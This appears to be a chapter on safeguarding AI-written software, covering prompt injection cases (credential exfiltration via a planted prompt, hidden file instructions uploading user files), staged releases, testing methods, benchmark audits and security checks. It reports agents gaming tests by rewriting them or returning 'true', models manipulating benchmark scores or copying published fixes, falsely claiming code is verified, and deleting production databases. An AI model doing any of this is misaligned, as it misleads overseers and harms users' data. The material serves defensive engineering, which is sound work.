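Models have become much better at resisting injection. In tests commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against three recent Claude models with the automated reviewer on, and none succeeded. But the attacks had been developed against an older model, and real attackers can adapt. In a separate benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt but 5–6% with 100 adaptive attempts.

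A model's judgement is least useful when the harmful instruction seems to come from the user. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher running a security exercise persuaded a colleague to give Claude Code a ready-made prompt. One of its ordinary-looking steps sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. In 25 repeated runs, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Anthropic concluded that only restrictions in the environment could have stopped this, by blocking the destination and keeping the credentials out of reach.

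Limits on what an agent may do can also have gaps. Cowork was allowed to contact Anthropic's own service, which it needs to work. An outside researcher reported that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. Anthropic had checked where the data was going but not whose account would receive it. It now accepts only requests tied to the user's session.

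These limits also can't stop injected text from causing an agent to write insecure code in a folder it is allowed to change. That code then moves towards release with the rest of the code.

### Releasing to a few users first

A feature flag is a switch in a program that turns a feature on or off for chosen users without installing a new version. It lets a team release a change to 1% of users, watch the results, and gradually add more users. With automatic rollback, the system restores the previous version or switches the feature off when errors or response times pass a set limit, without waiting for an engineer.

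Suppose a service has 100,000 users who each make ten requests a day, spread evenly over 24 hours. A new version has a fault that makes 2% of requests fail at random. One team releases it to everyone and discovers the fault after four hours. Another releases it to 1% of users and rolls it back after 15 minutes.

| | Full release, four hours | Release to 1%, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Users given the new version | 100,000 | 1,000 |
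| Requests it handles | about 166,700 | about 104 |
| Failed requests | about 3,333 | about 2 |

The staged release causes 1,600 times fewer failures. The smaller group accounts for a factor of 100 and the faster rollback for a factor of 16, so the staged release would still cause far fewer failures even if nobody noticed the fault for four hours.

The 15 minutes are optimistic, because with only 104 requests there is about a 12% chance that none fails. If the automatic rollback waits for five failures, to avoid reacting to chance errors, it will trigger after about 36 minutes on average. A small service may need to start with more than 1% of its users or wait longer at each stage. Some faults produce no error. A wrong refund, for example, looks like a successful request, so the team should also monitor figures such as the average refund.

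A new version released to only 1% of users can still damage every customer's records on the first day if it includes a clean-up job that runs on the shared database. An agent's direct command to the live system bypasses the staged release altogether.

Engineers need records of what their agents did as well as of the code they release. OpenAI (2026) keeps logs of its agents' requests, approvals and results, which its security staff use to work out whether an alert reflects expected behaviour, a mistake or something worse. Codex doesn't export these logs by default, so a team has to turn on the export before it needs the logs.

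Rolling back the code also leaves some kinds of damage in place:

| What the new version did | What remains after rollback | What the team still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted or overwrote records | The records are still missing or wrong | Restore them from a backup without losing newer data |
| Changed the structure of the database | The old code may no longer work with it | Reverse the change or repair the old version |
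| Exposed a secret key | Anyone who copied the key can still use it | Cancel the key, issue a new one and check how people used the old one |
| Exposed customers' data | Other people may have copies | Find out whose data it was and tell them |
| Sent emails or charged cards | Customers have the messages and the charges | Send corrections and refund each payment |

A team can avoid some damage by separating the irreversible step from the release. If a new version of the booking site no longer needs an old table of appointments, the team can release the code without deleting the table. Once the new version has run without trouble for a few weeks, someone can make a fresh backup and approve the deletion.

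## Testing code that nobody has read

Sandboxes and backups limit the damage from bad changes but don't show which changes are bad. When nobody reads the code, the main way to find out is to run tests, which compare what the program does with what the test writer expected.

### Unit, integration and end-to-end tests

A unit test checks one small piece of code by itself, such as the function that decides whether a customer may still cancel a booking. An integration test checks that several pieces work together, for example that a cancellation frees the slot in the database and stops the reminder email. An end-to-end test uses the finished site as a customer would, by logging in, clicking the cancel button and looking for the confirmation.

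Unit tests usually run in milliseconds, so an agent can run thousands of them after every edit, and a failure points to a small area of code. End-to-end tests are much slower and sometimes fail only because a page took too long to load. But they cover the whole path a customer depends on, including the connections between components that work well separately.

*Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a fault at one of these joins in Django, a toolkit for building websites. An incomplete repair changed a function that makes text safe to display on a web page, but missed a second function, which handles web addresses and needed the same change. The repair passed every existing test because the tests checked only what the first function returned and never ran the second.

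When a test suite passes, the program has given the expected results for the tested inputs on the machine that ran the tests. It may still fail on untested inputs, and the expected results may be wrong. The booking site's package refund code passed all its tests but paid a customer $200 instead of $240.

### A discount that fails at exactly $100

Suppose the owner of the booking site wants to take 10% off any order of $100 or more. The agent writes code that gives the discount when the total is *more than* $100. It then tests an order of $50, which should cost $50, and an order of $150, which should cost $135. Both tests pass. Together they run every line of the function, so its line coverage (the share of lines that the tests run) is 100%. Only a test of an order of exactly $100 would fail, because the code charges $100 instead of $90.

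Line coverage measures which code the tests run, even if they don't check what it does. Mutation testing is a stricter measure, in which a tool makes copies of the program, makes one small change to each, and runs the tests on every copy. If no test fails on a copy, the tests can't distinguish it from the original.

| Planted change | $50 order (test expects $50) | $150 order (test expects $135) | Does a test fail? |
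|---|---|---|---|
| "More than 100" becomes "100 or more" | $50 | $135 | No |
| "More than 100" becomes "less than 100" | $45 | $150 | Yes |
| The limit becomes 101 | $50 | $135 | No |
| The discount becomes 20% | $50 | $120 | Yes |

The tests detect two of the four changes, so this suite has a mutation score of 50% despite full line coverage. The first row shows that nobody has checked what happens at exactly $100, and the "fault" planted there is the correct code.

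A mutation tool can't determine that a $100 order should cost $90. An agent told to raise the score could read its own code and add a test that expects a $100 order to cost $100, which would treat the bug as correct behavior. Someone who checks the owner's request will instead correct the code and add a test that expects $90. All four kinds of change then make a test fail, although lowering the limit to $99 would still go undetected until someone tried a $99 order.

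Mutation testing is also slow, because the tool reruns the tests for each planted change. If the suite takes two minutes, testing 1,000 changes one after another takes more than 33 hours. Mutation testing therefore makes the most sense for code that has just changed and for rules about money or access.

Coverage still has some value. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports that coverage correlates strongly with bug detection when models write tests from correct code. Meta's 2024 tool TestGen-LLM used a model to write extra unit tests and kept those that compiled, passed reliably and raised coverage. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan et al., 2024) reports that the tool improved 11.5% of the classes (units of code) that engineers tried it on during test-writing events, and that the engineers accepted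 73% of its suggestions.

Meta's filter kept only tests that passed on the existing code, so those tests could catch later changes that broke working code but could not expose a bug that was already there. Today's models are far better than the ones Meta used, but the filter would have the same weakness with any model.

### Rules that must hold for every input

In a property-based test, someone states a rule and a tool generates many inputs to look for one that breaks it. For the discount, the rule could be that every order of $100 or more costs 90% of its total. If the tool picks whole-dollar amounts at random from 0 to 200, 100 tries have about a 39% chance of including exactly $100, and 1,000 tries have over a 99% chance. If the amounts include cents, the chance for 1,000 tries drops to about 5%, so the test should also deliberately include amounts around $100.

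The most useful rules don't repeat the calculation in the code. For the package refund, the refund plus the value of the used appointments, at the price the customer paid, should equal the original payment. If a customer who paid $400 has used four appointments at $40 each and the code refunds $200, the total is only $360, so the rule exposes the missing $40. Another rule could be that no customer can cancel someone else's booking, whichever customers and bookings the tool picks.

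A rule can also expose a problem in the requirement. Under the owner's discount, a $95 order costs $95 and a $100 order costs $90, which breaks the seemingly obvious rule that adding something to an order should never make it cheaper. The code is correct, and the owner has to decide whether the result is acceptable.

### When the same agent writes the code and the tests

An agent that has misread a requirement such as "100 or more" is likely to repeat the mistake in its tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write tests for faulty solutions to programming exercises. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when the model wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty code, and 25% when it wrote them in a fresh conversation from the task description alone.

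Coverage doesn't explain the difference, since average line coverage was above 95% for every model under both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from the descriptions alone and 7,789 when it could see the code and had to question its own first draft, but the larger set caught fewer faults. Giving a model the description as well as the code improved detection by only about two percentage points over the code alone, which suggests that the models relied mainly on the code once they could see it.

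The rates are probably too pessimistic for everyday work, because the researchers picked the hardest fault to detect in each exercise and most of the models were small. The comparison is more useful because writing the tests without the code helped all five models.

The same effect occurs with real bugs. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 on 318 functions from Java projects, each in a buggy and a repaired version. Overall, models that saw the buggy code wrote more tests that required the wrong answer and fewer that exposed the bug. For example, one function was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if they contained the same letters, but the buggy version treated them as different if Java stored them as different types of object. A model that saw this code wrote a test requiring that wrong result.

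AI-written tests can still be better than a project's existing tests. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), a model given relevant context from the project wrote tests that caught 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while the existing human-written tests caught 17.2%. The comparison favours the model, because its tests were of the kind written when someone fixes a bug, while the human tests were general-purpose. The result suggests that agents are good at writing tests for known faults.

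Finding unknown faults is harder, partly because a model has to find an input that triggers the fault and also work out the correct output. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that even corrected test suites caught at most about 30% of faults in AI-written code. The models had inputs that triggered the faults and a written description of the intended behaviour, so most of the remaining difficulty was presumably in stating the correct output.

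An agent's claim that it has tested its code is little reason to trust the code. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging* (2026) follows one database app that Google AI Studio built with Gemini 3.8 Flash. In every round of corrections, the tool described its code as verified, although errors remained. The paper concludes that patient testing can give even non-programmers a "bug-free" app. One app is not much evidence for that, and finding no more bugs doesn't prove that none remain.

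### Keeping the tests independent

The simplest precaution is to write the tests first, from the requirement. The owner, or a model that has never seen the code, can list the cases that matter, such as orders of $99.99, $100 and $100.01. When Konstantinou and colleagues made the descriptions vaguer, tests written from them still did better.

Existing code may have no written requirements. Zhao and colleagues had a model describe what each function was meant to do, then generated tests from that description. This worked well only when the request for tests included none of the code. For a rule about money, the owner should also read the description, because the model may have copied a bug from the code into it.

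The agent must not be able to change the tests. A team can keep them in a separate project that the agent has no permission to open, and have continuous integration run them on each change. This makes faults harder for the agent to fix, because it can't see what the failing test does. A detailed error message helps, but it also reveals what was tested, and an agent with enough attempts may fit its code to the tests one by one. The team should hold back some tests until the final check before release.

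When a team rewrites a program, the old version is another source of expected results. Sumner's team used Bun's existing tests for this, but a team can also record real requests, send them to both versions and compare the answers. This can reveal behaviour that nobody wrote down, like the payroll program's odd rounding. However, the old program's bugs count as correct in this comparison, and it can't test new features.

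User scenarios are independent in a different way, because they describe what someone wants to achieve without referring to the code. The scenario "A customer with six unused appointments cancels her package and gets $240 back" would have exposed the faulty refund, and a receptionist who knew the contract could have written it.

### Hidden scenarios at StrongDM

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to companies' systems, relies on scenarios instead of human code review. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, co-founder Justin McCarthy (2026) describes a three-person team, formed in July 2025, whose rules forbid humans to write or review code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* calls this choice striking for a security software company.

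The team began with ordinary tests but soon had trouble, because agents could pass a narrow test with code that always returned "true". They could also rewrite a test stored with the code to match whatever the code did.

The team replaced these tests with scenarios that each follow a user's task from start to finish. It often stores them outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) compares this with hiring an outside team of testers. The scenarios also resemble the "holdout" data that AI researchers keep out of a model's training so they can test it on examples it hasn't seen.

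When Willison visited in October 2025, simulated employees were asking for access to various systems while test agents worked through the scenarios. A model judges whether each run would probably satisfy the user, and StrongDM calls the share of runs judged satisfactory "satisfaction".

The simulated employees use copies of outside services such as Slack, Google Drive and Okta, which manages logins. Coding agents built these copies from the services' public documentation, and the team aimed to make them work with popular software libraries for connecting to the real services. StrongDM can run thousands of scenarios an hour on the copies without paying for each request or reaching usage limits. It can also simulate failures that would be dangerous to cause on a live service.

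This kind of testing could go wrong in several ways. An average score of 97% can hide a serious fault if the other 3% of runs gave people access to files they shouldn't see. The copies may not reproduce undocumented behaviour of the real services. The judge is also a model, and models can overrate AI work, as Epoch's trial showed. For the most serious failures, an exact rule such as "nobody outside the finance team can open this file" is a better test than a model's opinion.

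McCarthy gives no figures for faults or security incidents, so his account explains the method but doesn't show how well it works. Willison saw working demonstrations, which are better evidence than a description but don't show how the software performs in live use. He also worried about the cost, because McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI, which Willison puts at about $20,000 a month.

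Hidden scenarios don't have to take much work. The owner of the booking site could write twenty in an afternoon, keep them in a document the agent can't open, and ask a friend to try them before each release.

### What passing tests proved on SWE-bench

SWE-Bench Verified is a useful case because its tests are hidden and people have checked them carefully. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some of the tests fail until someone fixes the reported fault, and others check that the fix broke nothing else. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before it entered the benchmark.

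*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, March 2026), the audit that found about one in five "solved" repairs to be wrong, strengthened the tests with a form of mutation testing. The researchers had a model write wrong repairs that looked reasonable and passed the existing tests, then added tests that rejected them. Of the 11,041 repairs by the 30 leading agents that had passed before, 2,184 failed the stronger tests. The top agent's score, achieved with ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code model, fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

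One task required Django to pass a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret", so 25 repairs passed even though they would fail on a password stored as a number. Testing the discount only at $50 and $150 leaves the same kind of gap.

OpenAI found the opposite mistake when it audited 138 problems that its model o3 couldn't solve consistently. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the description had serious flaws, and many of the tests rejected correct repairs. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that didn't appear in the task. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, so the models had evidently seen this material in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

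OpenAI's audit changes how to interpret the 95% score that a model reached that June. OpenAI judged that flaws in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems make them extremely difficult or impossible to solve from the description. A model that scores 95% fails only 25 problems, so it must have solved at least 57 of the flawed ones. Some of those solutions may be good guesses, but others probably come from memorized published answers.

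OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests were again too strict, and others were too weak to reject an incomplete feature. If specialists have this much trouble writing fair tests, an ordinary company should not assume its own are adequate.

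Agents can also pass tests in unintended ways, like the two 2025 models that METR caught manipulating their scores. METR saw a simpler example in a separate study of coding tasks from public projects, where agents several times found the human-written fix on GitHub and used it. METR excluded these runs from its results. A company can reduce such shortcuts by restricting the agent's network access and protecting the tests, but it should also check how the agent reached any surprisingly good result.

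### What maintainers say about code that passes

A code change can pass its tests and still not be good enough for the project. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff read 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. They estimated that fixing the four that passed would take an average of 26 minutes each, mostly because of missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code.

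In a larger comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), four maintainers from three projects in SWE-Bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed some human-written repairs that their projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% counted as 50%. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI repairs that passed the tests.

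The newest model in that comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the share is probably lower for models from late 2026. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human contributor can revise the code after comments. METR says better instructions might solve many of the problems.

The maintainers' reasons matter more than the total for someone deciding whether to leave code unread. Some objected to long-winded code or a style that didn't match the project. Those are mainly concerns about technical debt, which might be tolerable in a private tool. But by reading the code, they also found faults that the tests had missed, where a repair didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code.

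### How late-2026 models do on whole applications

SWE-Bench tests repairs to existing code, but people who use app builders usually want a complete application. Replit and the investment firm Georgian built the ViBench benchmark for this, based on apps that Replit's customers had made. *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic tester that operates each app through a browser. The tester agreed with human experts on 99% of 1,082 test steps.

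Claude Opus 4.6 produced a fully correct result on the first try in only 46% of cases, and GPT-5.2 in only 42%. Seven of the nine models did worse when adding features to their own code than to a clean version of the app. An app could therefore become less reliable as its owner keeps asking for more features.

Models improved quickly after that. Vaezipoor's *Vibe Check* reports that by May 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87.8% of the benchmark's tasks and GPT-5.5 86.5%. These figures cover only building an app from scratch, while the earlier ones included adding features, so part of the increase may come from the change in tasks. They also don't show whether the newer models still have trouble extending their own code. Georgian has invested in Replit, which sells an app builder, although Replit also runs the benchmark about ten times a week to check its own product.

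A separate benchmark, Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1*, covers the newest models. Each model gets a description of less than a page and up to five hours to build a working web application. An AI agent then clicks through 20 to 60 tests, and a test passes only if every step works. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 83.5%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 80.9% and Gemini 4 Neon with 80.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 78.6%.

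The score is the average share of tests that an app passes. At 83.5%, an app with 40 tests would fail six or seven of them on average. That is impressive for about $22 of AI use and 40 minutes of work, but an owner would have to find and fix the failures before releasing the app to customers. No model consistently built apps that passed every test.

Both benchmarks test an app by using it, which is a good way to check whether its features work but can easily miss a fault like Moltbook's open database. Finding such faults also takes security scans and policy checks. Vals AI itself warns visitors not to enter sensitive information in the sample apps it hosts.

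### Where formal proof is practical

Any test suite leaves some inputs untried. A formal proof can cover all of them. Someone first writes the requirement as a precise mathematical statement, called a specification. A program called a proof checker then confirms each step of an argument that the code always satisfies it. For the discount, the specification has two parts:

- for every total *t* of at least 100, the price is 0.9*t*
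- for every total *t* from 0 up to but not including 100, the price is *t*

No proof exists for the agent's faulty code, because it breaks the first part at *t* = 100.

Proving code correct used to take too much work for almost all software. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) describes the proof of an operating system's core, which took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. Agents should greatly reduce this work, because a program can easily check a proof. The checker rejects every wrong step, so nobody needs to trust the agent or read its proof.

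Proving code correct is now practical when the code is small and stable, its requirements are exact, and failure would be serious. Encryption is the clearest case, and Firefox has included some proven encryption code since 2017. Access rules are another case. Amazon's developers proved properties of a simplified model of Cedar, a language for writing such rules. Because the proof covers only the model, they also feed random inputs to both the model and the real program and compare the results.

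Proving a whole booking website correct would make little sense. Much of what the owner wants, such as a page that customers find clear, has no mathematical definition, and the site relies on browsers and payment services that the proof wouldn't cover. The owner could still ask for a proof that the code calculates the discount correctly or that customers can cancel only their own bookings.

The specification can be wrong too, and so can the assumptions behind the proof. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems, all caused by false assumptions in the proofs. If the specification for the package refund wrongly charges $50 for each used appointment, an agent can prove that its code meets the specification for every possible customer, and the business will still underpay every customer who cancels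 after using an appointment. Someone who knows the contract has to read the specification, even if nobody reads the code.

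## Automated security and policy checks

A functional test of the booking site might confirm that customers can cancel their own appointments. Code can pass that test and still fail a security test, which has to confirm that nobody else can cancel them, whatever web address a visitor types or text they send. Automated security checks catch some of these hidden faults and can block a release that contains them.

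In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet to write Django's password-checking function. The agent's version passed the functional tests, which check the reply but not how long it takes. However, it replied immediately when an account had no usable password, while the safe version runs a dummy check so that every reply takes about the same time. An attacker who times the replies can work out which usernames exist and send scam emails to those people.

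### How often AI-written code is insecure

The password function is one of 186 tasks in a benchmark called SusVibes. Each task comes from an open-source Python project in which a programmer wrote a feature with a security flaw that was later fixed. The researchers removed the feature, asked an agent to write it again, and tested whether the new version worked and whether it had the old flaw. SWE-Agent with Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest rate of working code, at 57% of the tasks, but its code was both working and secure for only 11.8%.

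Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, runs an extended version with 200 tasks. The first two rows below come from its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, the September results from Compagna (2026), *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, and the last row from Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*.

| Agent and model | Tested in 2026 | Code works | Code works and is secure |
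|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | February | 55.3% | 7.8% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April | 84.9% | 24.0% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2% | 36.9% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.2 | November | 64.8% | 36.9% |

That is fast progress, but more than half of Fable 5.1's working solutions were still insecure. Endor Labs rejects any solution that seems to be memorized from the published fix. This removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions, so the model's lower functional score doesn't mean it writes worse code. The harness also affects scores. Fable 5 scored 29% on security in Cursor, about ten points more than in Claude Code (Compagna, 2026, *Claude Fable 5, take two*).

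These percentages don't measure how much AI-written code is insecure in general, because every task involves a feature that a programmer once got wrong. The original programmers would have scored zero on the security tests. SusVibes shows that agents often repeat human mistakes, but it can't show whether they make more mistakes than programmers do.

*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, July 2026) found a similar gap. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, solved 83% to 95% of 200 tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers also avoided the flaw that the task was designed to reveal. Checkmarx, which sells application security tools, paid for the study but says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions. An older benchmark, BaxBench, has models write the server side of web applications and then attacks the results with exploits that experts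 designed. It covers 13 types of weakness, compared with 79 in SusVibes.

Veracode, which sells code scanners, runs a simpler test. It gives models ordinary programming tasks in Python, C#, JavaScript and Java without mentioning security, then checks the answers for four kinds of flaw. The models don't have the tools or checks that an agent would have, according to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026). In its October edition, Veracode (2026) reported an average pass rate of 62%, up from 56% in July. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%.

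The average hides a large difference between flaws, which Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, sets out:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Passed in July | Passed in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | The program protects data with a method that attackers can break | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | Text from a user becomes part of a database command | 83% | 83.7% |
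| Cross-site scripting | Text from one user runs as code in another user's browser | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | A user can add false entries to the program's log | 12% | 12.6% |

Vonk explains that cross-site scripting usually has a standard fix, such as a function that displays text without running it, but log injection has no such function. A programmer has to trace the user's text through the whole application to see whether it reaches the log unfiltered, and models don't seem to be improving at this.

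The six-point rise is less certain than it looks. Veracode tested 18 models in October and 11 in July, so some of the gain may come from stronger models joining the list. Vonk also found that scores for the four flaws average 50.4%, well below the headline figure, and Veracode hasn't explained how it weighted them. The company called 73% a record, above a previous high of 68%, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini. That earlier test had 80 tasks, so one percentage point is less than one task.

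A model's score also doesn't determine how secure an app will be. In April 2026, Ong and Vikati had Claude Code and Codex build the same web app and ran 33 attacks on the results (*The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*). How well the apps withstood the attacks depended mostly on the framework, the ready-made foundation each app was built on. A beginner may gain more from a framework with safe defaults than from switching models.

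Concern about insecure AI code is older than coding agents. Xie cites a 2021 study of GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, that found vulnerable code in about 40% of security-sensitive scenarios. People still quote that figure, but Copilot has changed completely since then.

### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Researchers at Georgia Tech look for AI-written faults in real-world software. They start with CVEs, the entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. According to AppSec Labs' *AI wrote the code the CVE is still yours*, the researchers' tool traces the faulty code back to the change that introduced it, then looks for signs of an AI tool, such as a bot's email address or a line naming Copilot as co-author.

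The researchers had found 74 cases by 20 March 2026. Four days later, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* listed 78, including 43 of high or critical severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives monthly counts of six in January, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. Agents were writing much more code by then, so the rise doesn't show that the code got worse.

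The true number is certainly higher, because AI-written code often has no label, and Claude Code has a mode that removes it. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, gave the example of OpenClaw, which had more than 300 security advisories and appeared to be heavily vibe coded. His team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of them. He estimated that the real total was five to ten times the count, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. As with the well-known production failures, even a perfect count would not give a failure rate.

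### Secret scanning and static analysis

The first check, a secret scanner, can run before code leaves the developer's computer. It searches files for text that looks like a password or an access key. Many services issue keys in a recognizable format, so a scanner such as GitLeaks can find them with simple patterns. It would probably have found Enrichlead's exposed keys. It will miss a key in an unusual format, or one that the code assembles from several pieces. It also raises false alarms over made-up keys in tests and keys that are safe to publish, like the one in Moltbook's pages. If a real key has already reached a shared codebase, deleting the line isn't enough, because the project's saved history still contains it.

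Static analysis examines code without running it. To find SQL injection, for example, a tool such as CodeQL or Semgrep marks everything a visitor can type as untrusted. It follows that text from function to function and raises an alarm if the text reaches a database command without passing through a function that makes it safe. This works well for flaws with a recognizable pattern, but much less well when the flaw is something missing from the code. If the code for cancelling a booking never checks whose booking it is, the tool may find nothing wrong because no unsafe text reaches the database.

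Vonk describes a case on his own website where a scanner could easily raise a false alarm. His search page inserts results using a function that can run code hidden in them, the usual cause of cross-site scripting. He considers it safe because the search library cleans the text first, but a scanner that doesn't account for this cleaning would report a flaw. The flaw would become real if a later version of the library stopped cleaning the text.

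False alarms can outnumber real ones because most code has no serious flaw. Suppose a scanner checks 1,000 functions, ten of which are vulnerable. It finds eight of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the others, or about 50, so only eight of its 58 alarms are real. An engineer who has dismissed about six false alarms for every real one will start dismissing them faster, much as people do with approval prompts. A non-programmer can't tell the real alarms from the false ones and may ask the agent to make them all go away, which the agent could do by switching off the rule.

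A team can reduce this problem by letting only the most reliable rules block a release and requiring a written reason for each dismissal. Vonk puts a one-line comment beside every exception to a safe pattern.

AI models can also search code for flaws, and they find some that older tools miss. Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of how Claude Opus 4.6 found serious vulnerabilities, some of them decades old, in well-tested projects that other tools had fed random input for years. Models raise false alarms too. In NYU Tandon's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection*, New York University professor Justin Cappos said AI security tools had done better than expected, but he called many AI-generated bug reports "a lot of junk".

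### Dependency checks and invented packages

Most applications consist largely of packages that other people wrote. A dependency checker, such as npm audit, compares each package and version with a list of known vulnerabilities. Many of its alerts concern parts of a package that the app never uses. A team that gets dozens of these irrelevant alerts a week may stop updating packages promptly, even the few whose vulnerabilities do affect the app.

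The list contains only what someone has already reported. On the day of the Claude Code leak, attackers published malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript package, on npm, and a checker could not have recognized them at first. Xie points out that agents often ask for "the latest version" of a package or accept a wide range of versions, which lets a malicious release in automatically. A lockfile prevents this by recording the exact version of every package, so versions change only when someone updates the lockfile.

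Models also sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, as Jha and colleagues note. Usually the installation fails and the agent tries something else. But an attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can publish a malicious package under one of them, and then the installation succeeds. A list of known vulnerabilities won't include a package that appeared yesterday. A better check blocks any new dependency that is not on an approved list, or holds back packages that are very recent or have few users. This will also catch some good new packages, which someone then has to spend a few minutes looking up.

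### Infrastructure and packaging checks

Agents also write the files that configure servers, storage and networks. An infrastructure scanner checks these files for risky settings, such as a database that accepts connections from anywhere on the internet. It can't distinguish a public folder of shop photos from one of customers' invoices, so it will either flag both or miss both unless someone labels them. It also misses any setting that someone later changes by hand on the hosting company's website.

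Packaging checks examine what a team is about to publish. One of these is VibeGuard, the scanner that Xie published in April 2026 after the Claude Code leak. It looks for five kinds of problem:

- files that shouldn't be in the package, such as private keys and debugging logs
- packaging rules that are missing or out of date
- source maps that contain the original code
- passwords and keys written into the code
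- dependencies without fixed versions or with risky installation steps

Several of these checks confirm that something is absent. Xie argues that agents are bad at keeping things out because people ask them to add things. For example, an agent may create a file of secret keys so that the app runs on the developer's laptop, but nobody asks for the separate rule that keeps the file out of the published package.

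Each finding gets a severity, and a policy determines whether the findings together block the release. The default policy allows no critical or high-severity findings and at most five medium ones. It always blocks a release with a source map that contains original code. A stricter policy and a more lenient one are also available.

In Xie's test on eight small projects, VibeGuard detected every type of planted fault. It made 17 correct detections and raised two false alarms, both from the check on packaging rules. The three policies always gave the same result because the faults were so clear.

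Xie calls the detection rate an upper bound, because real projects will have subtler faults. The false-alarm test is weaker still, because only one project was clean. A tool that wrongly blocked half of all clean projects would have an even chance of passing it. VibeGuard produced 87 findings across the eight projects, including ten for the single copy of the Claude Code leak, so a busy team might well learn to ignore it. VibeGuard covers only JavaScript and Python packages and can't find faults that appear when a program runs.

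### Scans of the running app

The last kind of check attacks a running copy of the app. A scanner visits every page it can find, fills in forms with hostile text and examines the replies. It should run against a test copy, because it may submit orders or delete records.

Such a scan catches faults that come from the combination of code, framework and settings, whatever the code looks like. For example, requesting every address without logging in can reveal private pages that are open to strangers. Wiz did this kind of check by hand when it queried Moltbook's database with the public key.

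The scanner can't test pages it never reaches, such as one that appears only after a payment. To detect that one customer can cancel another's booking, it needs someone to give it two customer accounts and tell it which bookings belong to each. Its false alarms are often about pages that are meant to be public, such as a price list. Someone has to label these pages as public once, then remember to change the label if a page becomes private.

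### Two policy checks

A scanner looks for faults that many programs share. A policy check enforces a rule that one team has chosen, and it can be very short. This one requires access rules on every new table in the database:

```
for each table that the change creates:
    if row-level security is off for that table:
        block the change
```

And this one protects existing data. To "drop" a table is to delete it with all its records.

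```
for each command in the change:
    if the command drops a table
    and no authorized person has approved this change:
        block the change
```

Both rules run in continuous integration and don't rely on a model's judgement, so they work the same way at the end of a long session as at the start. The agent must not be able to edit the rules or record an approval itself.

| Incident | Row-level security rule | Drop-table rule | Another limit or check that could have helped |
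|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichlead | Unlikely to fix the paywall or the keys | No | A secret scan for the exposed keys |
| Moltbook | Yes, if it had run from the start | No | A scan of the live app with its public key |
| Replit and Lemkin | No | Only if the live database had refused direct commands | A production database closed to the agent |
| PocketOS | No | No, the deletion went through the hosting company | A token that couldn't delete data |
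| Claude Code leak | No | No | Inspection of the finished package |

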